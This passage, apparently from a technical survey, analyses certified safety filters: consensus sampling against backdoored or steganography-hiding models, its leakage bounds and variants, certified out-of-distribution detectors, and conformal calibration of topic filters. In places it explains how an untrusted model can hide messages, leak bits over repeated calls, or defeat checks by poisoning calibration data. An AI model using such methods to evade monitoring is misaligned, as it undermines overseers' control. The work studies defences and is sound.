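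The main concern is harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output. Steganography, for example, hides a secret message in an ordinary-looking text or picture, and with some schemes an inspector without the key cannot practically detect it. But the models' probabilities can expose the message, because the model that hid it gives that exact output a far higher probability than the others do.

### One acceptance by hand

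Let m be the number of models (the paper calls it k) and s the number assumed to be safe. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and samples an answer y from it, so the chance of proposing y is the average of the m models' probabilities. It then computes all m probabilities for y and accepts the answer with probability

(mean of the s smallest probabilities) / (mean of all m probabilities).

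If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose that two models assign an answer probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02, and that s = 1. The mean is 0.11 and the smaller probability is 0.02, so the algorithm accepts the answer, once proposed, with probability 0.02/0.11, or about 0.18. The probability that a round both proposes and accepts the answer is therefore 0.11 × (0.02/0.11) = 0.02, the smaller of the two models' probabilities.

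This algorithm is the randomised rule with a cap of 1. The average of all the models replaces the proposal model L, and the mean of the s smallest probabilities replaces the guide's score G(y). When s is less than m, the algorithm is certain to accept an answer only if every model gives it the same probability.

The next example has three models and s = 2. Models 1 and 2 are safe, and model 3 strongly favours an unsafe answer, X.

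| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of all | Mean of two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.367 | 0.250 | 68% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 60% |
| C | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.045 | 28% |
| X | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.307 | 0.010 | 3% |

Picking a model at random would return X 31 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for one round of consensus sampling.

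### The bound for every unsafe set

For any set U of unsafe answers, the probability of returning an answer in U is guaranteed to be at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where a model's risk is the total probability it gives to U.

The proof first bounds the risk of one round. The probability of proposing y cancels, as it does with a single guide, so one round returns y with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest values. This is at most the mean over any s models, including the s models that are safest for U as a whole. Summing over the answers in U shows that one round returns an unsafe answer with probability at most the average risk of those s safest models. There are at most R rounds, which gives the factor of R.

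The proof never uses the contents of U, so the guarantee holds for every set at once, and nobody has to define what is unsafe. Running the algorithm also doesn't require knowing which models are safe.

Like VALID's factor of T, the factor of R is often loose. The probability Z that one round accepts something is 0.405, the sum of the "mean of two smallest" column. The exact multiplier has the same formula as VALID's, with Z as the acceptance rate and R as the number of attempts. After ten rounds, the system returns X with probability 2.5 per cent, while the theorem's bound is 10 per cent.

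Kalai and colleagues also bound how much the untrusted models can influence a reply. They prove that the algorithm behaves as if the safe models had written R drafts and the untrusted models could then affect only which draft the user receives or whether the system abstains. This choice among R + 1 options conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is about 2.3 bits with four rounds (R = 4).

This limit applies to one request, and the paper warns that leakage can accumulate over repeated calls. At 2.3 bits each, 29 replies could in principle reveal a secret of about 67 bits. Cohen exploited the same weakness in near access-freeness.

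### A reference that reads the prompt

Unlike VALID's guide, the models in consensus sampling take the prompt as input, so the bound is only a multiple of their risk on that prompt. If one wording makes the risk high for all of them, the guarantee is useless.

Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than m − s models to defeat the guarantee. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions, and the same jailbreak often works on many models. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, suggested that today's models might have a 5 per cent chance of being jailbroken, in which case a factor of ten leaves little protection. The factor matters much less for harms that a safe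 model would cause with a probability of, say, 10⁻¹².

This makes consensus sampling a poor replacement for a topic filter. Three general-purpose models would all answer a harmless question about tax, so they would probably agree on an off-topic reply. The deployer would need several models that each stay on topic, but many models instructed to do so still answered the disguised off-topic questions in *OffTopicEval*.

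In exchange, the deployer doesn't have to define the domain, collect in-domain text or assemble a set of forbidden answers. The bound also covers the total probability of all unsafe answers, whereas VALID's domain certificate bounds the probability of each answer separately. But the deployer usually can't calculate the bound, since that requires knowing the safe models' risk.

### Overlap and abstention

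The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, so its usefulness depends on Z, which depends on how much the safe models agree. Kalai and colleagues define the overlap of a group of models as the sum, over all answers, of the smallest probability that any of the models gives it. The overlap ranges from 0, for models that never write the same answer, to 1, for identical models. For two models, it is one minus their total variation distance.

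Suppose two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2. Whatever the third model does, the second-smallest of the three probabilities for an answer can't be below the smaller of the two safe ones. The mean of the two smallest is at least half the second-smallest, so Z is at least 0.1 and the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This limit is 35 per cent after ten rounds. It takes 44 rounds to fall below 1 per cent, and the risk bound is then 44 times the safe models' average.

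The general theorem requires more than half of the models to be safe. It replaces 0.9 with 1 − Δ/s, where Δ is the largest overlap among any m − s + 1 of the safe models. Without a safe majority, the risk bound still holds, but the untrusted models can make the system always abstain by assigning zero probability to every output the safe models might generate.

Long answers reduce overlap even when models differ only in trivial habits. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two equally good words, and one picks the first word 55 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent. Their overlap is 0.9 for a single choice, about 0.32 after 100 independent choices and 0.0015 after 1,000. Kalai and colleagues point out that real choices aren't independent, since a good model tends to continue with the convention the text already uses. They still regard low overlap between language models as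 a crucial limitation, citing experiments in which Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

Their suggestions for increasing the acceptance probability are mostly untested. One is to restrict the method to short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. Another is to have a small model write every answer using hints from different large models, on the assumption that the small model is too weak to hide anything. A deployer can also multiply the acceptance probability by a slack factor of 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. This is the smooth-CP-k rule with a cap of 2^L, and it loosens the risk bound by the same factor.

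### What the optimality theorem says, and a hard-threshold counterpart

Kalai and colleagues prove an optimality result for several models, similar to the one for the randomised rule with a single guide. A system's risk factor is the largest ratio between its probability for any answer and the average probability that any s of the models give that answer. They prove that every other system does worse than consensus sampling on abstention rate, risk factor or both, which makes consensus sampling Pareto optimal.

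The proof first considers systems that never abstain. The best of these returns each answer with probability proportional to the mean of the s smallest probabilities the models give it, which yields a risk factor of 1/Z. Any other such system must return some answer y more often than this one does, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. If the s models that give y the least probability are the safe ones, the other system's risk factor is above 1/Z. Abstaining half the time halves the risk factor of any system, so the same distribution is best at every abstention rate.

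The theorem takes the models and s as given, assumes that abstention is harmless, and covers the worst case over the possible sets of safe models. It doesn't establish that the answers are good or that a deployer has chosen s correctly.

A hard-threshold version would accept an answer only if the mean of all the models' probabilities was at most c times the mean of the s smallest. Its risk bound would be R × c times the safe models' average. With a cap of c = 1, it would reject nearly everything, since all the models would have to give the answer exactly the same probability. Even with a higher cap, it might accept nothing. Suppose that two models write either "colour" or "color", and one chooses the British spelling 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. With s = 1, both answers have a mean of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.1, so the hard rule rejects both at any cap below 5, although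 the overlap Z is 0.2. In general, the hard rule needs a cap of at least 1/Z to be sure of accepting anything, and the deployer doesn't know Z in advance. The randomised rule accepts a share Z of proposals without anyone having to estimate Z.

The hard rule does have the advantage of excluding some outputs that consensus sampling can return. In the three-model example with a cap of 2, it accepts A and B and rejects C and X. One attempt returns an answer 53 per cent of the time, with a risk factor of 1.67. Two rounds of consensus sampling return one 65 per cent of the time, with a lower factor of 1.60. But they return X with probability 1.6 per cent, while the hard rule never returns it. The theorem's guarantee does not reflect this advantage because it also covers the case where B is the unsafe answer. If most harmful outputs look like X, with one model far out of line with the others, a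 hard threshold could be safer in practice despite its worse guarantee.

### Experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on strings of 64 bits. One safe source made every string equally likely, and the other set each bit to 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source fixed between 1 and 16 secret positions to spell out a message and filled in the rest at random. The researchers ran 20,000 trials at each setting, with one to five rounds. The algorithm suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones and abstained less often with more rounds.

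The formulas predict the size of these effects. The two safe sources have an overlap of about 0.87, so with a 16-bit message Z is about 0.44, and five rounds end in abstention about 6 per cent of the time. The message gets through about once in 30,000 requests, compared with one in three for a source picked at random. A one-bit message gets through about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a random source. This is consistent with the theorem, because an ordinary string contains the right bit half the time.

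The second experiment used images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Two sources sampled from it normally, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 images that contained one. The researchers then ran the algorithm with s = 2 on 30 prompts.

| Rounds | Abstention, from the formula | Abstention, observed | Secret images returned |
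|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0% | 0 |

With 30 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of secret images extends up to 12 per cent. The test was also easy, as its designers acknowledge by calling it a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The unsafe source was deterministic and gave its own image a probability of 1 and every ordinary image a probability of 0. The ratio for every ordinary image is therefore 4/3, so a hard threshold with a cap of 4/3 would have separated the two kinds of image perfectly.

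### Results with language models

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, ran consensus sampling on fine-tuned language models as a baseline for their own method. They wanted to learn a useful skill from several datasets without learning the bad habits found in only some of them. In their first test, two models ended every response with a joke, but one began its responses with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". In the medical tests, some models had learned from harmful advice and the rest from sound advice. In the last test, models labelled requests to a voice assistant by purpose, in a fixed format.

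| Test | Models | s | Rounds | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different opening words | 2 | 1 | 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Medical advice, five of six models harmful | 6 | 1 | 20 | 89 of 320 |
| Medical advice, one of four models harmful | 4 | 1 | 20 | 2 of 80 |
| The same four models | 4 | 3 | 20 | 78 of 80 |
| Labelling requests, the same four models | 4 | 1 | 20 | 326 of 360 |

Consensus sampling rejected every response in the first test because the opening word alone made each one very improbable under the other model. As Kalai and colleagues had predicted, it did much better on labels, which are short and leave little room for variation.

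In the fourth row, the stronger assumption s = 3 means that one dissenting model can no longer block an answer. The system answered nearly everything and gave only one piece of bad advice. Independently built models would probably do less well, because the three sound models here were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed. The assumption was also correct here. When Narang and colleagues tested a different rule, which required the support of three of the four models at each token, bad advice rose from 1 in 80 responses with one harmful model to 36 in 80 with three.

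The guarantee was too weak to be of much use in these tests. The three sound models gave bad advice in about 4 per cent of their responses, which over 20 rounds gives an upper bound of 83 per cent on the filter's rate of bad advice. The actual rate was about 1 per cent, but only the theorem's bound applies to prompts that nobody has tested.

Narang and colleagues' own rules compare the models at each token, so one disputed word doesn't rule out the whole response. The simplest rule takes the lowest probability that any model gives each token, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. In the first test, it kept the joke in 305 of 320 responses and never produced either opening word. However, rescaling raises the probabilities above those minimums, by a factor of nearly eight at one token in an example from the paper. These factors multiply over a long answer, so the rule gives no useful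 bound on the probability of a whole answer.

### Answering instead of abstaining

Abstention may suit a topic filter, which should often refuse, but it is a nuisance in a system meant to answer ordinary questions. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Cui, Fu and colleagues remove abstention with a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling. It runs the same R rounds but keeps each rejected draft and its acceptance probability. If all R rounds fail, a "trace phase" shortlists up to s drafts with the highest acceptance probabilities, adds up the m − s largest model probabilities for each, and returns the draft with the largest total.

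Its guarantee has two terms. The probability of an unsafe answer is at most

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the trace phase returns something unsafe. Cui and colleagues call the second term negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. That is true only if Z is reasonably large. In the medical test where consensus sampling answered 2 of 80 requests, the other 78 would have gone to the trace phase, and the theorem doesn't bound ρ.

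The trace phase's use of the largest probabilities to choose a draft is also questionable, because an untrusted model can inflate them. In the three-model example with two rounds, the trace phase returns X whenever X is among the rejected drafts, which raises the overall probability of X from 1.6 to 28 per cent, almost as high as if a model were picked at random. With ten rounds, the trace phase is needed less than 1 per cent of the time and does little harm.

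The reported results look much better than this. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* describes 8,000 simulated runs per experiment, in which the safe models' probabilities came from three Qwen models and the unsafe ones were perturbed versions of them. The main result is a "safe rate" of 77 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for consensus sampling. This rate is the share of requests for which a safe model wrote the final answer, so every abstention lowers it. The table separates abstentions from answers that unsafe models wrote.

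| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe author / unsafe author / abstains | Reliable version: safe author / unsafe author |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 20% / 8% / 72% | 83% / 17% |
| Half of the models unsafe | 16% / 12% / 73% | 81% / 19% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1% / 16% / 83% | 68% / 32% |

The reliable version answers every request, and most of its answers come from safe models. But it returns more answers from unsafe models than the original algorithm does in all three settings, and about twice as many in two of them. Neither figure measures harm directly, since an unsafe model can write a harmless answer. The original algorithm still looks preferable for a deployer who would rather refuse a request than risk a harmful reply.

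Cui and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the system tosses a coin after R failed rounds and either abstains or enters the trace phase. With a fair coin, this halves the second term of the bound. In another variant, if an answer later proves unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and stops using that model for similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90 per cent of the models identified this way were unsafe.

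## Certificates for small input changes and for false rejections

VALID's certificate limits the probability of each answer under every prompt. Some image detectors instead come with a proof that small changes to an unfamiliar image can't make it look familiar, while calibrated detectors limit the share of in-distribution inputs they reject. Both involve randomness, but in different places from the randomised rule.

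### Interval bounds around an image

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class it was trained on. The highest probability is its confidence, and a simple detector rejects any image for which this confidence falls below a threshold. An attacker can defeat this detector with almost invisible changes to the image. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested a photograph of a chimpanzee on classifiers trained on ten classes, none of them apes. One classifier, which had been trained to give low confidence to unfamiliar images, gave the class "dog" a probability of 15 per cent. After an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, that probability rose to 100 per cent.

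Their own method, GOOD, comes with a proven upper limit on confidence for all such changes at once. The permitted changes form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ, which contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ρ. GOOD uses interval bound propagation. This replaces each pixel value with an interval from ρ below it to ρ above it, then works out layer by layer an interval that must contain each value inside the network. For a layer with weights W, offsets b and an increasing activation function h, the bounds are

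upper = h(W⁺ × upper input + W⁻ × lower input + b)

lower = h(W⁺ × lower input + W⁻ × upper input + b),

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Take a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 from the inputs 0.5 and 0.4. Its value is 0.8. With a radius of 0.01, the upper bound is 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.39 + 1 = 0.85, and the lower bound is 0.75.

The last layer gives each class a raw score. Let u(j, l) be the upper bound on how far the score of class j can exceed that of class l anywhere in the ball. The confidence is then at most the largest value, over all classes j, of

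1 / Σ exp(−u(j, l)),

where the sum runs over all classes l, including j itself. If there are ten classes and none can lead another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23 per cent. For the chimpanzee, GOOD's bound was 22.7 per cent. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10 per cent.

No step involves chance, so the bound holds with certainty. But it can be loose, because the intervals ignore how units depend on each other. If two units both equal x, their difference is always 0, but intervals of radius 0.01 allow any difference from −0.02 to 0.02. These errors build up with depth, so GOOD needs fairly shallow networks and a training loss that keeps the bounds small.

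Bitterwolf and colleagues measured success by the area under the ROC curve, allowing the attacker to alter every out-of-distribution image but no in-distribution one. The guaranteed area is a proven minimum under any permitted attack. At a radius of 0.03, GOOD separated in-distribution photographs of house numbers from images of everyday objects with a clean area of 0.997 and a guaranteed area of 0.981. For handwritten digits and letters, the clean area was 0.990, but the guaranteed area was only 0.033 at a radius of 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white.

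CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was also difficult because the unfamiliar training images included some objects from those classes. Forcing low confidence on all the unfamiliar images therefore lowered confidence on familiar ones too. In one version, GOOD80, Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the worst-case loss only to the easiest 80 per cent of unfamiliar images. Against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, this raised the clean area from 0.700 to 0.856 but lowered the guaranteed area from 0.542 to 0.423.

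### A separate certified discriminator

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided much of this cost by certifying only a small second network. Their method, ProoD, has an ordinary classifier and a discriminator that estimates the probability p(in|x) that the image x is in-distribution. The system combines them as

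p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) × p(in|x) + (1/K) × (1 − p(in|x)),

where y is a class and K is the number of classes. When the discriminator is sure that an image is unfamiliar, the result is close to an even spread over the classes. Since no class probability from the classifier can exceed 1, the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) × (the highest p(in|x′) in the ball).

With ten classes and a discriminator output of at most 0.2 throughout the ball, confidence can't exceed 28 per cent, however badly the attack misleads the main classifier. Interval bounds are needed only for the discriminator, which has five layers, so the classifier can be any depth.

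The table gives results from Meinke and colleagues for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01, now with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The group retrained GOOD on a different collection of unfamiliar images, so its scores differ from those above.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, clean / guaranteed | House numbers, clean / guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence training, no certificate | 94.9% | 0.911 / 0 | 0.973 / 0 |
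| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 0.767 / 0.471 | 0.908 / 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.898 / 0.461 | 0.983 / 0.533 |

ProoD has almost the same accuracy and clean detection as the uncertified method, but its guaranteed areas are close to 0.5, the value for a detector that guesses. They are low because the discriminator is weak. Even without an attack, its area against CIFAR-100 was only 0.629. Loose bounds don't explain the low values, because actual attacks brought the areas to within 1.4 points of the guaranteed values.

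Anyone deploying a detector must also choose a threshold, and an area under the curve doesn't guarantee any particular rejection rate. Meinke and colleagues found that with a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of in-distribution images, no method of the time, including their own, gave a useful limit on the share of attacked images accepted. In later tests on CIFAR-10, the proven limit was 100 per cent for ProoD and 72 per cent for GOOD, averaged over several collections that included pure noise.

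### Smoothing with random noise

Those later tests come from Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, who used randomised smoothing. This method averages a classifier F over noisy copies of the image:

S(x) = the average of F(x + δ), with normally distributed noise δ of standard deviation σ in each pixel value.

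A small change to x shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, so the classifier's average output over those copies can't change quickly, whatever the classifier's design. In smoothing, the size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

Let p be the highest class probability in S(x). Franco and colleagues prove that if p is above one half, the confidence stays at or below

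p + √(2/π) × Φ⁻¹(p)

for every change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The noise limits the slope of S to √(2/π)/σ, and multiplying this by the radius gives the second term. With σ = 0.12 and p = 0.6, the radius is 0.03 and the bound is 0.80. Above p = 0.66 or so, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. It also doesn't apply at or below one half, which is where a detector should place unfamiliar images.

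A standard formula avoids both problems. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state it, a smoothed probability of p can rise within a radius ρ to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ρ/σ).

For p = 0.6 and a radius of 0.03, this gives 0.69 instead of 0.80. For p = 0.2 and a radius of 0.05, it gives 0.34.

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise, so the system estimates it. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a failure probability of 0.001. If the classifier labels 2,000 of those copies "dog", the true share is below 21.3 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. Using this figure instead of the observed 20 per cent raises the bound from 0.34 to 0.35. Unlike an interval bound, this one can be wrong by chance, on average for up to one image in a thousand.

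The full system, DISTRO, puts a denoising model in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. On CIFAR-10, both systems had a clean area of 0.987, averaged over several kinds of unfamiliar image, and a guaranteed ℓ∞ area of about 0.60. The area based on smoothing was 0.890 for DISTRO and 0.524 for ProoD.

This last improvement is hard to interpret because the 0.890 is not a proven minimum and the radius varies from image to image. When p was at or below one half, Franco and colleagues had no bound and gave the image a score of 0, the best possible score for an unfamiliar image. They warn against comparing the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ areas, which are based on balls of different sizes. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 change of 0.55, but the largest radius that smoothing can certify with 10,000 samples and σ = 0.12 is about 0.38.

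More noise would extend the radius, but it can hide the features that make an image unusual. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) calls this a major limitation of smoothing for detecting faults in photographs of products. Its certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that score above the threshold. The theorem as printed is about the average score, but when most copies score above the threshold, only the median is guaranteed to be above it. For example, if 60 per cent of copies score 1.1 and the rest score 0, the median is above a threshold of 1 but the average is 0.66.

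### Newer results for time series

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, apply median smoothing to detectors that look for anomalies in sequences of measurements, such as readings from a water system. They score many noisy copies of a sequence and raise an alarm if the median score exceeds a threshold. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.25 to the sequence can move the median no lower than the 31st percentile of the original noisy scores. If that percentile is above the threshold, no change of that size can suppress the alarm.

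An attacker can also shift or stretch a sequence in time, which may produce a large ℓ2 change without altering its meaning. Liu and colleagues therefore convert the certified ℓ2 radius into a radius for dynamic time warping, a distance that first aligns the two sequences. The converted radius is smaller for jagged data, and it is zero if the sequence varies too much within a few time steps.

Results varied widely across the benchmarks. For one detector on the water data, the method certified 99.5 per cent of inputs at an average radius of 0.19, with almost no change in detection quality. A detector that gives almost every input the same decision can also be very easy to certify. On credit-card data, the method certified 99.9 per cent of another detector's decisions, although that detector's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) had fallen from 0.192 to 0.003.

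Under attack on one data set, the F1 score was 0.948 with this certificate's method, 0.761 with ordinary smoothing and 0.084 without a defence. The certificate does not guarantee the measured score of 0.948, because the attacker's budget of 1.0 was larger than the typical certified radius.

### What the noise changes, and what the ball leaves out

In all these smoothed detectors, noise affects the score, and the detector then compares the score with a fixed threshold. Averaging over more copies makes the decision more repeatable. The randomised rule for VALID instead uses an exact score and introduces chance only in the decision.

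The noise also adds a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues say a smoothing certificate usually takes about 2,000 runs of the model per input, while interval bounds take roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs. VALID needs one score from each of its two models for every proposed answer, whether its rejection rule is randomised or deterministic.

A ball certificate covers only inputs close to one original. If GOOD certifies one chimpanzee photograph, an attacker can still look for another that has no useful bound. This problem would be worse for a topic filter, because a chatbot's user can rewrite the whole request and has no reason to stay near any original wording. Within the ball, however, an interval bound limits the detector's score with certainty, whereas VALID's certificate limits only a probability.

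### A limit on false rejections

Calibration requires nothing but a fixed score and a sample of in-domain examples. Suppose a deployer has the scores of n in-domain answers, with higher scores meaning that an answer looks more off-topic. The conformal p-value of a new answer with score s is

p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1).

The filter rejects the answer if p is at most α, the permitted false rejection rate. A small p-value means few in-domain answers looked as strange as this one. The p-value is not the probability that the answer is in the domain.

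With n = 50 and α = 0.05, the filter rejects an answer when at most one calibration score equals or exceeds its score, since 2/51 is below 0.05 and 3/51 is above it. A new in-domain answer is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so it lands in the top two and is rejected with probability 2/51, or 3.9 per cent. This is more than a fifth below the plain rule's upper limit of 5 per cent. As *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) notes, these p-values can only be multiples of 1/(n + 1), so most values of α fall between two possible rejection rates.

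The randomised version uses the rest of the allowance. If A calibration scores are above s and E are equal to it, then

p = (A + u × (E + 1)) / (n + 1),

where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. In the example without ties, the filter still always rejects an answer in the top two places. It now also rejects one in third place if u is at most 0.55. The false rejection rate is (2 + 0.55)/51, which is exactly 5 per cent. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the general result that this "smoothed" p-value makes the error rate exactly α, while the plain one only keeps it at or below α.

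This coin has the opposite effect from VALID's. It makes the filter reject more inputs, which raises the true rejection rate. The coin matters less as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 examples, the plain rule's false rejection rate is already 4.995 per cent. A deployer could avoid the coin by using 59 examples instead of 50, because the plain rule's rate would then be 3/60, or exactly 5 per cent. With fewer than 19 examples, the plain rule can't reject anything at this α.

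Both guarantees average over the choice of calibration examples. Once the deployer has drawn a set of 50, the plain rule's actual false rejection rate is fixed but unknown, and there is a 28 per cent chance that it exceeds 5 per cent. A larger set reduces this uncertainty, which is a better reason to collect more examples than reducing the small rounding loss.

### A measured comparison

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compared the two kinds of p-value on email. They used three scorers to estimate how likely each message was to be phishing or spam, and calibrated each scorer on 2,000 legitimate messages with α = 0.01. One scorer was BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned for the task. The other two were older general models that they only prompted for a probability.

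| Scorer | Distinct scores | Plain: unwanted mail caught / legitimate mail flagged | Randomised: caught / flagged | Decisions that depend on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 99.5% / 0.6% | 99.5% / 0.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 87.5% / 0.8% | 88.1% / 1.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 56.4% / 0.1% | 80.0% / 1.1% | 17.2% |

Randomising raised J for GPT-4o from 0.56 to 0.79. GPT-4o gave many messages the same score, so the deterministic rule had to flag all of a tied group or none of it. Flagging the next group would have caught 88.7 per cent of unwanted mail but also flagged 1.5 per cent of legitimate mail, which was over the target. The randomised rule flagged that group about three-quarters of the time. Its false rejection rate was 1.1 per cent, slightly over the target because the test set is finite. Under the Neyman-Pearson lemma, randomising can help when scores are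 tied, as they were here.

With the randomised rule, two runs using different random numbers gave different decisions on 7 per cent of messages. Bista and colleagues preferred repeatable decisions for a system whose alerts go to human analysts. They also tried averaging three GPT-4o scores per message, which produced 105 distinct values. With the plain rule, this caught 73.2 per cent of unwanted mail and flagged 0.5 per cent of legitimate mail, so a finer score recovered much of the benefit without randomising the decision itself.

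Ties are rare among VALID's likelihood ratios, as they are among BERT's scores, so a randomised p-value would change little for VALID. The GPT-4o result also isn't evidence about VALID's own randomisation, which doesn't depend on ties.

A low false rejection rate doesn't ensure that most rejections are correct. When Bista and colleagues assumed that 2 per cent of mail was unwanted, the calibrated BERT filter wrongly flagged 58 of every 10,000 messages. Those errors still made up 22 per cent of everything it flagged.

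### Exchangeability and the attacker

The rank argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration answers and the new in-domain answer is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. The deployer must also fix the score before looking at the calibration answers, because a model trained on them would usually score them as less strange than new ones.

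A prompt written to get past the filter doesn't come from that source. The false rejection guarantee can still hold for honest users, because it concerns only their answers, but it doesn't limit how often an attacker succeeds. An attacker who can influence the calibration set does more damage. In the example with 50 answers, the filter's limit is the second-highest score, so planting two answers with enormous scores would let almost everything through.

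Ordinary changes in traffic also break exchangeability. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate mail from one collection and tested it on another, and the false rejection rate was 2.1 per cent against a target of 1 per cent. If the total variation distance between the two sources is d, the guaranteed upper limit on the false rejection rate rises from α to α + d. For two visibly different styles of text, d may be close to 1.

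Calibration can allow for an attacker who makes only small changes. Zargarbashi and colleagues do this for a test that takes little compute and decides whether to trust a classifier's prediction. They want the test to approve at most 5 per cent of predictions that an attack has altered. They add noise to the calibration images and to each new input, which lets them use the smoothing formula to find a stricter target. For a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7 per cent.

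On ImageNet, this test approved 56 per cent of images using 51 model runs per image, while the usual smoothing certificate approved 70 per cent using 2,000. The test needs fewer runs but gives a weaker guarantee. It limits only the average rate of wrong approvals, whereas the usual certificate covers each approved image separately with high confidence. The unaltered images must still be exchangeable with the calibration set.

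### Calibrated rejection for language-model services

In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply calibration to requests before the language model writes anything. A simple linear classifier computes an off-topic score from the model's internal representation of the request at one layer. They use labelled examples to find the layer that works best, then set the threshold on a separate in-domain set. The check added only 1.5 per cent to the time of a single model run.

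The filter's stated limit on false rejections is ε + 1/(M + 1), where ε is the target and M is the number of calibration requests. With a target of 5 per cent and 50 requests, the limit is about 7 per cent, slightly weaker than the p-value guarantee. In five tests with a 5 per cent target, the filter rejected between 1.1 and 8.6 per cent of in-domain requests and at least 94 per cent of off-topic ones.

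Results were much more mixed in a broader set of tests. The table gives the share of requests rejected by the linear score and by a score based on distance from typical in-domain requests, again with a 5 per cent target.

| Requests | Linear score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Translation text sent to a film-review service | 100% | 100% |
| Banking requests sent to a travel service | 94% | 92% |
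| Banking requests of unsupported kinds | 4% | 18% |
| Supported banking requests, reworded by a model | 13% | 100% |
| New requests of the supported kind (film reviews) | 6% | 5% |

In the third row, the linear score rejects unsupported requests less often than the 5 per cent allowed for supported ones, so it is no better than guessing. The calibration guarantee can still hold, because it places no requirement on off-topic requests. The linear score rejected 94 per cent of off-topic requests in an earlier test on the same banking collection, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

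The fourth row shows that exchangeability can fail badly without an attacker. The distance score rejected every reworded request, although the requests kept their original meaning and the service should have answered them. A deployer who calibrated on one group of customers could have the same problem with customers who write differently.

SCOPE also includes a running test for streams of off-topic requests. The test starts with an evidence value of 1, multiplies it by about 6 after each rejection and by about 0.74 after each acceptance, and raises an alarm at 100, so three rejections in a row at the start are enough. If the stream's rejection rate never exceeds the calibrated limit, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the test runs. The evidence value tends to grow once more than about 15 per cent of requests are rejected. Such a test could help a deployer notice someone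 repeatedly probing a filter, though Li and colleagues tried it only on stored data and warn that real traffic may adapt.

### Calibrating VALID's threshold

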